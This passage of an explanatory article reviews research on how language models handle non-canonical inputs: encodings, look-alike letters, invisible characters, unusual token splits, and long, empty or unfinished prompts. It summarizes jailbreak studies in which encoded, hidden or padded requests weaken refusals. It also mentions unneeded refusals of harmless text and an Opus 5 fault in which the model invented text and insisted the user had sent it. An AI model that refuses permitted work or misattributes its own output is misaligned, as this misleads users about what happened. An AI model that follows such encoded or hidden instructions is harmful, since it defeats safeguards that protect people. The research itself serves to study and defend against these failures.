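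Even a complete reset would not explain how much memorized text a model leaks. The open LLaMA models also diverged but almost never produced memorized text afterwards. The amount probably depends on what the model memorized, how easily it reproduces that text, and what makes it stop repeating.

### Do newer models have the same weakness?

Yona and colleagues traced the circuit only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads of a more recent model still had first-token sinks. The developers tried adding a separate learned sink to absorb the unneeded attention, but the first token remained the main sink in some heads, and they left the learned sink out of the final design.

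The circuit behind the sink may differ in other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts, each of which is missing from some models that still have sinks. Sun and colleagues also found that sinks do not require enlarged vectors. When they added an extra normalization step after each block, the largest internal value fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed (46.0 to 44.7 percent). A patch that stops neurons from enlarging vectors might therefore do little in a model with a different design. The more general part of the account is the averaging of identical values, which doesn't depend on particular neurons.

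Much shorter runs also have an effect. *When More Becomes Less* found that repeating a word up to 30 times can make it less likely to be predicted one clause later. The paper also measured the share of attention that this later position gave to the whole block of copies in four models. As the number of copies increased from 3 to 30, the share rose from 11 to 47 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 6 to 29 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3 to 24 percent in OLMo-2-7B. It stayed roughly flat in ModernBERT-large, which learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

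The crowding-out formula predicts most of the rise in the Qwen and OLMo models. If each copy attracted a constant amount of attention relative to the rest of the prompt, the shares at 3 copies would imply about 55, 39 and 24 percent at 30 copies. The measured shares are close to these or somewhat lower, so a special circuit doesn't seem necessary to explain why a short run gets so much attention in these models.

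The later drop in the word's probability is harder to explain, since more attention to a word might be expected to make it more likely. The study measured attention without changing it, and the cause remains unknown. Instruction training did not remove the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model whose versions before and after that training can be compared. The average drop from a word's highest probability to its probability after 30 copies was 46 percent before the training and 55 percent after it.

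## How do models handle familiar text in an unfamiliar encoding?

Repeating one word many times puts a familiar token in an unfamiliar arrangement. A script can just as easily write a familiar message in an unfamiliar form, such as Base64 or Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones. This script is longer than the one that repeats "apple" because it has to contain the message, but anyone who already has the message needs only one more line of code to convert it.

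### What each change does to the tokens

The word "cat" is enough to show the differences. The splits below are typical of tokenizers that separate letters from digits, though vocabularies vary.

| Change | Result | Likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | cat | cat |
| Look-alike letter | cаt, with a Cyrillic "а" | c, а, t |
| Invisible character after the "c" | looks like cat | c, the invisible character, at |
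| Digits for letters | c47 | c, 47 |
| ROT13 | png | png |
| Base64 | Y2F0 | Y, 2, F, 0 |
| Different cut | cat | c, at |

If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a" in "cat", the word looks the same on screen, but the new letter has a different Unicode number, so the tokenizer cannot use its entry for "cat". An invisible character inside a word also breaks it up. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, is still readable for most people, but the model receives tokens that normally stand for numbers.

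ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It turns "cat" into "png", the name of an image format and a common token with a different meaning. Base64 splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one character. These groups don't line up with letters, so a word's encoding depends on where it starts within a three-byte block. For example, "cat" becomes "Y2F0", but with a space in front it becomes "IGNhdA==", which shares no characters with the first version. A model that reads Base64 without decoding it step by step has to learn three spellings of every word, one for each starting position.

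In the last row, the text does not change. A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps, and each gap can have a cut or not, so there are up to 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to divide the string into tokens. There are up to four for "cat" and about 550 billion for a string of 40 characters. The actual number is lower because the vocabulary lacks many of the longer pieces, but it still grows exponentially with the string's length. The canonical tokenization is the one the tokenizer produces. Someone who can only send text to a model always gets that one. Using another requires an interface that accepts token numbers, as open models have.

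### Two ways to fail

A model may fail to decode a request and answer something else, or it may understand the request and comply, although it would have refused the same words in plain text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the second failure mismatched generalization. It can occur with encodings such as Base64, which are common in pretraining data but rare in post-training data.

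The team sent 32 harmful requests to three models and sorted the answers by hand into harmful, safe and unclear. In plain text, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each complied with one request and Claude v1.3 with none. In the most effective Base64 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoded text and gave 29 unclear answers. GPT-4 gave no unclear answers and complied with 11 requests, and Claude v1.3 complied with 12.

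The share of harmful answers, *h*, depends on two things:

*h* = *r* (1 − *s*)

where *r* is the share of requests that the model understands and *s* is the share of those that it handles safely. GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently understood three requests and complied with one. GPT-4 understood all 32 and complied with about a third. Three requests are far too few to measure *s*, but the numbers show how a more capable model can become less safe on a rare form without its safety training getting any worse. If *s* stays at two-thirds while *r* rises from 9 to 100 percent, *h* rises from 3 to about 33 percent.

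GPT-4 still refused two-thirds of the Base64 requests, so its safety training partly carried over. It carried over better to leetspeak, which GPT-4 nearly always understood, and GPT-4 complied with only 9 percent of those requests. GPT-4 had more trouble reading ROT13, and 62 percent of its answers to ROT13 requests were unclear. Wei and colleagues expected later models to learn such codes. They argued that safety measures must be as sophisticated as the model itself, which would mean, among other things, extending safety training to encoded requests.

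### Counting the two failures separately

Many safety tests count only how often a model complies, so a model that understands nothing gets a perfect score. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) avoids this by sorting responses into four categories. A response is harmful compliance if the model understands the request and gives usable help, and safe if the model refuses or answers without such help. It is a comprehension failure if the model misses the meaning, for instance by answering a different question. Empty or garbled responses are indeterminate.

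Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests, then used fixed rules to produce six altered versions of each. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered both the original and altered requests, giving 10,500 answers in total. Another language model classified most of the answers.

| Version | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
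| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Emojis added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 0.7% |
| Leetspeak with look-alikes | 2.4% | 62.4% | 34.5% | 0.7% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% | 1.3% |

On average, none of the six versions made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But the averages mostly reflect Mistral 7B, which gave 85 percent of all harmful answers and complied with 91 percent of the requests even in plain text. Emojis raised its compliance rate to 98.7 percent but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 12 to 0.3 percent.

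The low rates for leetspeak and Base64 are mainly due to reading failures. Of the 343 requests that a model had complied with in plain text, 299 led to a comprehension failure when encoded in Base64, and only 34 led to a safe response. The models were often confidently wrong. Mistral wrote that it had decoded a request about attacking a database, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. In leetspeak, "step" becomes "573p", and Mistral interpreted "step-by-step" as an image of 573 by 573 pixels. With look-alike letters, Llama 3.1 8B included some Cyrillic text in 23 of 300 answers, probably because its training text contained those letters mostly in languages such as Russian.

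Maddula's results do not show the shift that Wei and colleagues predicted. Gemma 2 9B failed to understand only 16 percent of the Base64 requests and Llama 3.1 8B only 27 percent, while the other three models failed to understand more than 90 percent. Yet Gemma 2 complied with only 0.7 percent of the requests and Llama 3.1 with none. These two models may have learned to refuse harmful requests even when they are encoded, or they may refuse anything that looks encoded. The data do not show which explanation is right, because Maddula counted a short refusal as safe whether or not the model understood the request, and included no harmless encoded requests.

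The classification of comprehension failures is also uncertain. A human annotator checked 29 of them from the last three rows of the table, confirmed 19 and reclassified two as harmful compliance. If those 29 were typical, about 140 of the 2,048 comprehension failures in those rows would be harmful answers, nearly twice the 74 that the table counts. Harmful compliance would still be only about 5 percent, far below the rate for plain text. The models were also compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may have reduced their comprehension. Several versions of the text added emojis or a new sentence frame along with the change in spelling.

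Larger models will probably understand more of the encoded requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b misunderstood only 4 percent of the leetspeak requests and complied with 1.7 percent. Maddula reports its results separately because of inconsistent settings, which apparently also caused all its Base64 answers to be empty.

### Hidden instructions and tools

A program can also write an entire message in invisible characters and hide it inside visible text. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested two ways of doing this. One writes each letter as eight zero-width characters that stand for zeros and ones, so "cat" takes 24 characters. The other uses Unicode's tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic alphabet, so "cat" takes three.

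Each test contained a trivia question and a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves counted how often five models gave only the hidden answer, with and without a tool for running Python code.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

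With the tool, a model can decode the message by writing a few lines of Python, even if it didn't learn the encoding in training. The tool raises *r* in the formula without further training, so a model's size is a poor guide to what it can read once it has tools.

These averages exaggerate the danger from a stranger's web page or email. In three of the four test conditions, the system prompt told the model that hidden text was present, and in two of those it also explained the code. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1 percent without the tool and between 0 and 11 percent with it. The hidden instructions were also harmless, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's safety training applies to hidden text.

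The two companies' models differed in which encoding they followed more often. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70 percent of the zero-width messages and almost none of the tag messages. Claude Opus 4 obeyed all of the tag messages and 48 to 68 percent of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that the tokenizers cause the difference. This is plausible even when Python does the decoding, because the model probably has to copy the invisible characters into its program first, which it can do only if it can tell their tokens apart.

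### Chinese characters built from other pieces

Moderation is a useful test because a model can err by missing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts with characters altered in two ways. One method splits a character into its visible parts, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口 ("strength" and "mouth"). The other replaces the parts with similar-looking symbols from another script, such as the Japanese カロ.

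People can still read the altered text. Two annotators identified 99 percent of the altered characters they saw without any context. Over 176,916 comparisons, altering the posts raised the share of harmful posts the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other posts they flagged by 4.7 points. Altering only the words that made a post harmful hurt performance more than altering only the other words.

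The models kept 75.7 percent of the decisions they had gotten right on the original text. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because many wrong answers became right. In a smaller, balanced subset, the models were right about 65 percent of the time on the original text. If that holds for the whole set, they lost about 16 points of correct answers and gained about 11. Some of these changes are probably ordinary instability on borderline posts, since human annotators also often disagreed about the labels.

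Wang and colleagues also had the models write down the visible text and their interpretation of it, to find the first step that went wrong. Depending on how strictly the researchers compared the text, 17 to 34 percent of answers misread the visible characters, 10 to 15 percent read them but did not recover the original message, and 27 to 39 percent recovered it and then gave the wrong label. Safety training failing to apply to altered characters may explain part of the last group, but not all of it, because the models also mislabelled about a third of the unaltered posts in the balanced subset.

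Warning the models about disguised characters helped little. In the balanced subset, it raised the share of correct decisions that survived the cross-script changes from 76.2 to 77.6 percent. Showing the text as an image helped more with the cross-script symbols (80.7 percent) but made split characters harder. The image results come from the ten models that accept images, so the comparison is rough. Still, the improvement with images suggests that part of the problem lies in the tokens, because Japanese symbols that look like the right strokes have quite different token numbers.

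### The same text cut into different tokens

Ordinary text split into tokens in an unusual way is the rarest input in this family. Developers nearly always train a model only on the canonical tokenization, so other tokenizations are almost completely absent from training. If rarity alone caused failures, models should do very badly on them.

Models mostly don't handle familiar text in an unfamiliar encoding well, at least in English. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on questions from 20 benchmarks, once with the canonical tokens, once with each token split at random, and once with every character as its own token. The table shows the average share of their original score that the models kept.

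| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how much performance the models kept, because over half of the benchmarks were multiple-choice and guessing alone earns part of the score. OLMo's result on one set of science questions fell from 77.0 to 39.6 percent, so it kept about half its score. But guessing gives about 25 percent, so OLMo lost over 70 percent of its advantage over chance. The correction for Qwen is much smaller.

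Some unusual ways of splitting text even improved Llama's results. Splitting it into single characters raised accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent on letter-counting questions and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent on matching code to a description. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's score on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

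Zheng and colleagues traced this ability to the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. Before that stage, models given text split into single characters produced text full of spelling mistakes, though often on the right subject. The base version of Llama 3.1, which has had no post-training, and the chat version understood the words about equally well. Both could repeat an unusually split word over 90 percent of the time, but neither could tell one from a misspelled word. Plausibly, both treat the input as bad spelling, and the base model continues in the same style while the chat model has learned to answer in correct English however the user writes. In a smaller model, training on conversations produced this ability only if the format clearly separated the user's message from the answer.

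Models can read text split into tokens in an unusual way more easily than they can continue it. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) looks at prompts that stop partway through a token, so that the model would have to complete the text with a combination of tokens it never saw in training. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next German word correctly 88 percent of the time when the prompt ended at a token boundary and 27 percent when it ended partway through a token.

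### Differences between languages

The results for English are a best case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages with three chat models (*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*). Splitting the text into tokens at random points lowered the average score by 23.8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 percent in Qwen3 8B and 9.9 percent in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting it into single characters lowered the score by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 percent, respectively. Scores fell more in languages for which the tokenizer normally needs more tokens per word.

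Cutting words into smaller pieces also makes the input longer, which could explain the drop in performance. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this with cuts that increased the number of tokens by at most 5 percent. Scores on science questions stayed almost the same in English (88.0 to 87.9 percent), French and Chinese, but fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 66.9 to 62.5 percent in Hindi. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the drop in Hungarian and Hindi.

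The most informative comparison comes from seven South Asian languages excluded from the main analysis. Qwen's tokenizer already splits these languages almost into single characters. A typical Bengali sentence can be split in only a few thousand ways with Qwen's vocabulary, but in about 10<sup>64</sup> ways with Gemma's, which has longer pieces for Bengali. Switching to single characters lowered Qwen's scores by an average of 4 percentage points across the seven languages and Gemma's by 13. Both models received the same characters, but only Qwen had been trained on these languages in small pieces. Qwen's scores were also lower to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

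Larger versions of Qwen3 did slightly better. On a set of mathematics problems, random cuts lowered performance by 21 percent in the version with 4 billion parameters and by 16 percent in the one with 14 billion. Training on varied cuts also helps, according to both Ghosh and Jyothi and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026).

Splitting text into tokens in unusual ways can also weaken refusals. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that three models still understood harmful requests split this way, and could be made to answer them about as effectively as with leading attacks of the time. The method searches for a suitable split with the model's help, so its inputs are not easy to produce in the sense used here. The result still shows that mismatched generalization can occur when the characters of the request are unchanged.

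### Characters split across tokens

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a model fails on the canonical tokenization of a text but handles the same text when it is tokenized in an unusual way.

Most characters outside the Latin alphabet take two to four bytes. Byte-pair encoding doesn't keep each character's bytes together, so some tokens contain only part of a character. Suppose character A consists of the bytes a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> and character B of b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>b<sub>3</sub>. The tokenizer may encode AB as a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub> followed by a<sub>3</sub>b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>b<sub>3</sub>. Neither token is valid text by itself. The first could be the start of dozens of characters, so the model needs the next token to identify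 the character.

Jang and colleagues looked for pairs in which two such tokens complete each other but come from different scripts, and so have probably never appeared side by side in the training text. Because under-trained tokens were already known to cause problems, they discarded the half of each vocabulary that looked least trained by Land and Bartolo's indicators. They then asked five models to repeat up to 100 of these pairs and counted a pair as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four prompts. For comparison, they tested pairs of complete tokens with about the same amount of training. They also retested the original text, split at character boundaries.

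| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Original text, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The middle column is weaker evidence than the last because the researchers chose the incomplete pairs for being unlikely combinations and matched the complete pairs to them only on how well trained their tokens were. In the last column, the text is identical. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, most failures disappeared when the text was split at character boundaries, even though the tokenizer never produces that split and it left more tokens to retain. GlitchPatch repairs glitch tokens on the same principle. The new split did not help in Command R and helped only partly in Exaone. Jang and colleagues found no clear reason,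 though Command R's vocabulary is much larger than the others'.

Like leftover user names, these pairs are easy to type and easy to list from a public vocabulary. The five vocabularies allow between 36,000 and 1.5 million of them, few enough to test, unlike all possible pairs of tokens. Before training, developers could prevent the problem in most models by stopping merges from crossing character boundaries.

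### Are well-trained parts enough?

A model may be able to handle an input it has never seen if all the input's parts are well trained. This hypothesis would explain much of this evidence. Single letters occur in many contexts, so a chat model can read "cat" as three single-letter tokens even though its tokenizer never splits the word that way. Models fail on glitch tokens because the tokens themselves are barely trained.

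Jang and colleagues' results contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, because the incomplete tokens they tested came from the better-trained half of the vocabulary and still failed. That is a loose standard, but complete tokens that met it did much better. The variety of a token's training probably matters as well as the amount. An incomplete token appears only next to the few tokens that can complete its character, so the model learns it only in those combinations.

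The token for a single space is also fairly rare, because tokenizers usually merge a space with the following word. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that in web text this token most often comes before a number. They added it to the end of the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. Six of eight older open models became more likely to answer harmful requests, and Vicuna 7B went from answering 3 percent of them to 100 percent. Many of the answers began with a number, as if the model were starting a list. The two Llama models hardly changed. Users normally cannot edit the template, so this result is more useful as evidence about training than as a practical attack.

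Leetspeak and ROT13 are a different kind of exception because their tokens are common and appear in varied contexts, but with other meanings. Extensive training on "573" as a number does not help a model read it as "ste", and may make it harder. Cutting a word in unusual places avoids this problem because its letters stay the same. Look-alike letters fall in between, which fits their moderate rate of comprehension failures. A model has to learn Base64 as a separate system, so the difference between models that can read it and models that cannot is especially large.

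A better version of the hypothesis is that models cope with a short input when each part has appeared in varied contexts and keeps its usual meaning. These conditions are not sufficient for long inputs, where the number of parts can cause difficulty even if each is easy to recognize. The word "apple" meets both conditions, but a few thousand copies of it can make a model fail.

Researchers could test this hypothesis by counting how many different neighbours each token has in an open corpus. If it is right, tokens with few neighbours should fail in new combinations more often than equally frequent tokens with many.

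## What do very long, empty and unfinished prompts do?

A prompt can also be unusual just because of its length. One line of code can produce a million tokens of filler, and sending an empty message requires no code. With a very long prompt, the model has to relate tokens that are much farther apart than in most of its training text, while an empty prompt gives it almost nothing to respond to.

### How a model keeps track of position

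The attention formula contains nothing about the order of the earlier tokens, so a model needs another signal for position. Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position *i*, it turns the arrow of pair *m* by the angle *i*θ<sub>m</sub>, where

θ<sub>m</sub> = *b*<sup>−2*m*/*d*</sup>

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key, *m* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1, and *b* is a constant, 10,000 in the original design. When a head compares the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, pair *m* adds

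*r*<sub>m</sub> cos((*i* − *j*) θ<sub>m</sub> + φ<sub>m</sub>)

to their product. The factor *r*<sub>m</sub> is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and φ<sub>m</sub> is the angle between them before any turning. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

For example, a head with 128 entries has 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, so even short texts cover all its angles. The slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full circle. If a developer trains the model only on pieces of 8,192 tokens, this pair never turns by more than 54 degrees. With φ = 0, its cosine stays between 1 and 0.58, so it always raises the score. At a distance of 32,768 tokens, it has turned by 217 degrees and its cosine is −0.80, so it now lowers the score, which training did not prepare the network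 for. In this example, 14 of the 64 pairs never complete a circle in training.

Developers usually stretch the encoding before they offer a longer window. Raising *b* to 500,000 slows the slowest pair so much that it turns only 18 degrees over 131,072 tokens. This also changes the angles of most other pairs, so the model needs more training on long documents, such as the 50 billion tokens at the end of Olmo 3's pretraining. The model has then been trained on distant positions, but still far less than on near ones.

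### Other reasons why length could hurt

Even at familiar distances, a long prompt gives each token more competitors. Suppose a head gives one relevant token a score 10 points higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones. The relevant token's share of the attention is then

*e*<sup>10</sup> / (*e*<sup>10</sup> + *n*)

The relevant token gets 96 percent of the head's attention when there are 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 18 percent when there are 100,000 and 2 percent when there are a million. To keep the 96 percent at a million tokens, the head would have to increase the relevant token's lead by 6.9 points. Repeating a word many times draws attention away from an instruction in a similar way, but in a very long prompt any text has this effect.

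Post-training may add a separate problem. Its example conversations are mostly short, so a model might process a long prompt correctly but have had little training in refusing harmful requests at that length.

These causes should produce different test results. Untrained positions should harm performance on every task once the prompt passes a certain length. Diluted attention should cause a gradual decline, which should be smaller when the relevant text stands out. If post-training lacks long examples, accuracy could stay high while refusals change. Several causes can operate at once, so it helps to measure accuracy and refusals together.

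### Accuracy in long prompts

A model can fail on prompts much shorter than its advertised context window. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models simulated tools and multi-step tasks, then padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens, and in one case 800,000. They chose the easiest version of each task to make length the main obstacle. Grok 4 Fast, which accepts 2 million tokens, got much worse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of random padding and scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano, which accepts a million, declined more gradually, from 80 to 40 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points.

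Untrained positions would produce a sudden drop like Grok's, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that Grok's developer may have trained it mostly on shorter sequences. But the content of the padding also mattered. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored higher with passages of fiction than with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. If position were the only problem, all padding of the same length would have the same effect. The random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, so they probably included some under-trained ones.

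Padding hurt performance more when it came after the task description than when it came before. When the padding comes after, the model has to attend back across all of it to reach its instructions. Diluted attention and a lack of training on long distances could each explain this result.

Newer models do much better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives results for MRCR, a test where a model must reproduce the answer to a particular one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. Agentpedia, a website that cites Anthropic's system card, gives scores for GraphWalks, a test where the prompt is filled with the links of a large network and the model must identify the points that a search from a given start would reach.

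| Test | Model | Shorter prompts | Longest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight similar requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K tokens) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR, eight similar requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can find text in a prompt of nearly a million tokens despite distant positions and diluted attention. Tasks with more steps are still harder. On GraphWalks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scores 97.5 when it only has to find which points link directly to a given one, 18 higher than on the search.

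*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on prompts of 128,000 tokens, and up to 365,000 for some tasks. Several models did well at first, but all of them did much worse as the tasks got harder. A low score on a long prompt may therefore be due as much to the task as to the prompt's length.

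### Does filler weaken refusals?

One attack fills a prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and it works better as the number of examples grows. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated which part of such a prompt makes it effective. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with up to 128,000 tokens of examples, followed by one of 50 harmful requests that the models normally refused. Then they replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, ordinary prose, meaningless placeholder Latin, or a single example repeated many times.

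In the Llama models, harmless examples weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones. Placeholder Latin weakened them about as much, and notably more in Llama 3.1. The overall pattern changed little whether the researchers filled the 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Kim and colleagues conclude that a prompt's length matters more than its content.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because each of these prompts also contained an instruction meant to undermine the model's refusals. In an earlier experiment with a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted even harmful examples until the prompt approached its maximum length. The filler therefore made an existing attack more effective, but these results don't show that it removes refusals by itself.

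With example dialogues, the attack's success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Untrained positions cannot explain the first peak, because every model was trained at those lengths millions of times.

A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training suggests a different cause. Before post-training, harmful examples were more effective, as expected from a model that imitates its prompt. Afterwards, the model resisted harmful examples better but had become more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against the original attack, so the training may have covered long runs of harmful dialogue but not long runs of anything else. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the comparison involves only one model, and a model without post-training has not learned to refuse.

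More recent models refuse harmful requests fairly reliably in long prompts if nothing besides length makes them less likely to refuse. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests word for word inside longer texts and ended each prompt with a neutral question. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100 percent with no added text, 96 percent at 16,000 tokens and 95 percent at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the decline. Its share fell to 72 percent at 16,000 tokens and 55 percent at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100 percent.

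The requests come from a public test set that developers know well, so models might do worse on less familiar ones. Length had a smaller effect than the form of the request. When Fu and colleagues split each request into fragments that the model had to put together, the average fell to between 52 and 60 percent with no added text, and to between 40 and 45 percent at 64,000 tokens.

In Hadeliya and colleagues' agent tests, padding the prompt made one model refuse more often and another less often. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40 percent with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives its final rate as about 10 percent, but the results section reports a fall by half. Fewer refusals did not make Grok more dangerous in this test, because by then it could hardly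 complete any task. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the added refusals. A model may well decline because it has lost track of its instructions.

A change inside the network may also contribute. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that, for harmful requests, an internal signal linked to refusal in Qwen3-14B weakened as the model's own reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

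Much less is known about how current models refuse at a million tokens. The nearest measurement is of GPT-4.1-nano at 800,000 tokens, where it refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model from 2025, so it is a poor basis for predicting what GPT-6 Astra would do.

### Empty prompts

In a chat template, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it after the message, and a third opens the model's own turn. Someone who runs an open model can end the prompt after the first marker. The model then continues with the most likely text, a user's message. In 2024, the Magpie project used this method to make training conversations with Llama 3 chat models, without writing any requests.

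The invented messages resemble post-training data because the model learned from that data what follows the marker. To show that a model had memorized a particular conversation, though, a researcher would need to find the text in the training data, as Nasr and colleagues did for ChatGPT with text from web pages.

Users of a closed model cannot leave the turn open, because the provider's software adds the closing marker, but they can send a nearly empty message. *I sent Claude Opus 5 …* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 649 calls to Claude Opus 5 through Amazon Bedrock and 720 through Anthropic's interface. The blogger had Claude run the tests, asked an OpenAI model to check the statistics, and published the raw responses.

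Most near-empty messages got a short, sensible reply, often a remark that the message seemed to be empty. Markdown, a simple formatting language, uses certain marks for functions such as drawing a dividing line. But when a message contained only one of these marks, Opus 5 often wrote an entire document, such as a short story, a technical specification or a fake interview. Ten identical calls produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens. The equivalent mark in HTML, the language of web pages, did not have this effect, so emptiness alone did not cause it.

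The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation:

| Setting on Anthropic's interface | Runs in which Opus 5 wrote a document |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| A one-line persona that mentions no conversation | 9 of 12 |
| Reasoning switched on, no system prompt | 10 of 12 |
| Reasoning switched on, with the one-line persona | 1 of 12 |
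| A system prompt that describes a user and a chat | 0 of 24 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but the gap between most runs and none in 24 is too large to be chance. The calls also set off unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's system stopped 10.7 percent of the 720 responses as refusals, nearly all of them after unfinished documents. One unfinished title for an imaginary maintenance log led to a refusal in all 12 attempts, although nothing in it was harmful.

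### The missing text that Claude Opus 5 wrote

In late July 2026, users reported a related fault in Opus 5. When a prompt introduced some text but ended before including it, the model sometimes wrote the missing text itself. It produced requests for help, arguments with a chatbot and whole conversations between a user and an assistant. If the user then asked about the text, the model replied firmly that the user had sent it.

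*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum thread, contains widely varying reports of the effect. One participant saw it in about 70 percent of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times in Claude's web interface with its memory feature off, then succeeded through the programming interface. At a 70 percent success rate, 30 failures in a row would have a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>16</sup>, so conditions must have differed. Prompt wording, punctuation and reasoning settings all varied. One participant compared accounts on the same plan and concluded that some could not show the effect at all.

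Some participants said Anthropic had patched the effect. Nicholls, in *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), describes several hundred responses and reports that the effect became unreliable in Opus 5 from 2 August, while the older Opus 4.8 still showed it. A patch is likely but unconfirmed, because Anthropic had not commented publicly.

The forum reports are good evidence that the fault existed, because many people reproduced it independently and shared their conversations. The blog's logged calls show something similar with a different trigger. But we can't reliably estimate how often the fault happened from the forum reports, because the 70 percent figure comes from one person who didn't say how many attempts they made, and people tend to post their strangest results.

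Nicholls thinks it very unlikely that the texts were other users' private messages, which was a popular theory. The texts used phrases typical of Claude, and many responses contained details from Nicholls's saved memory, which could not have come from a stranger's conversation. Post-training also includes so many user messages that a model can invent new ones without copying any.

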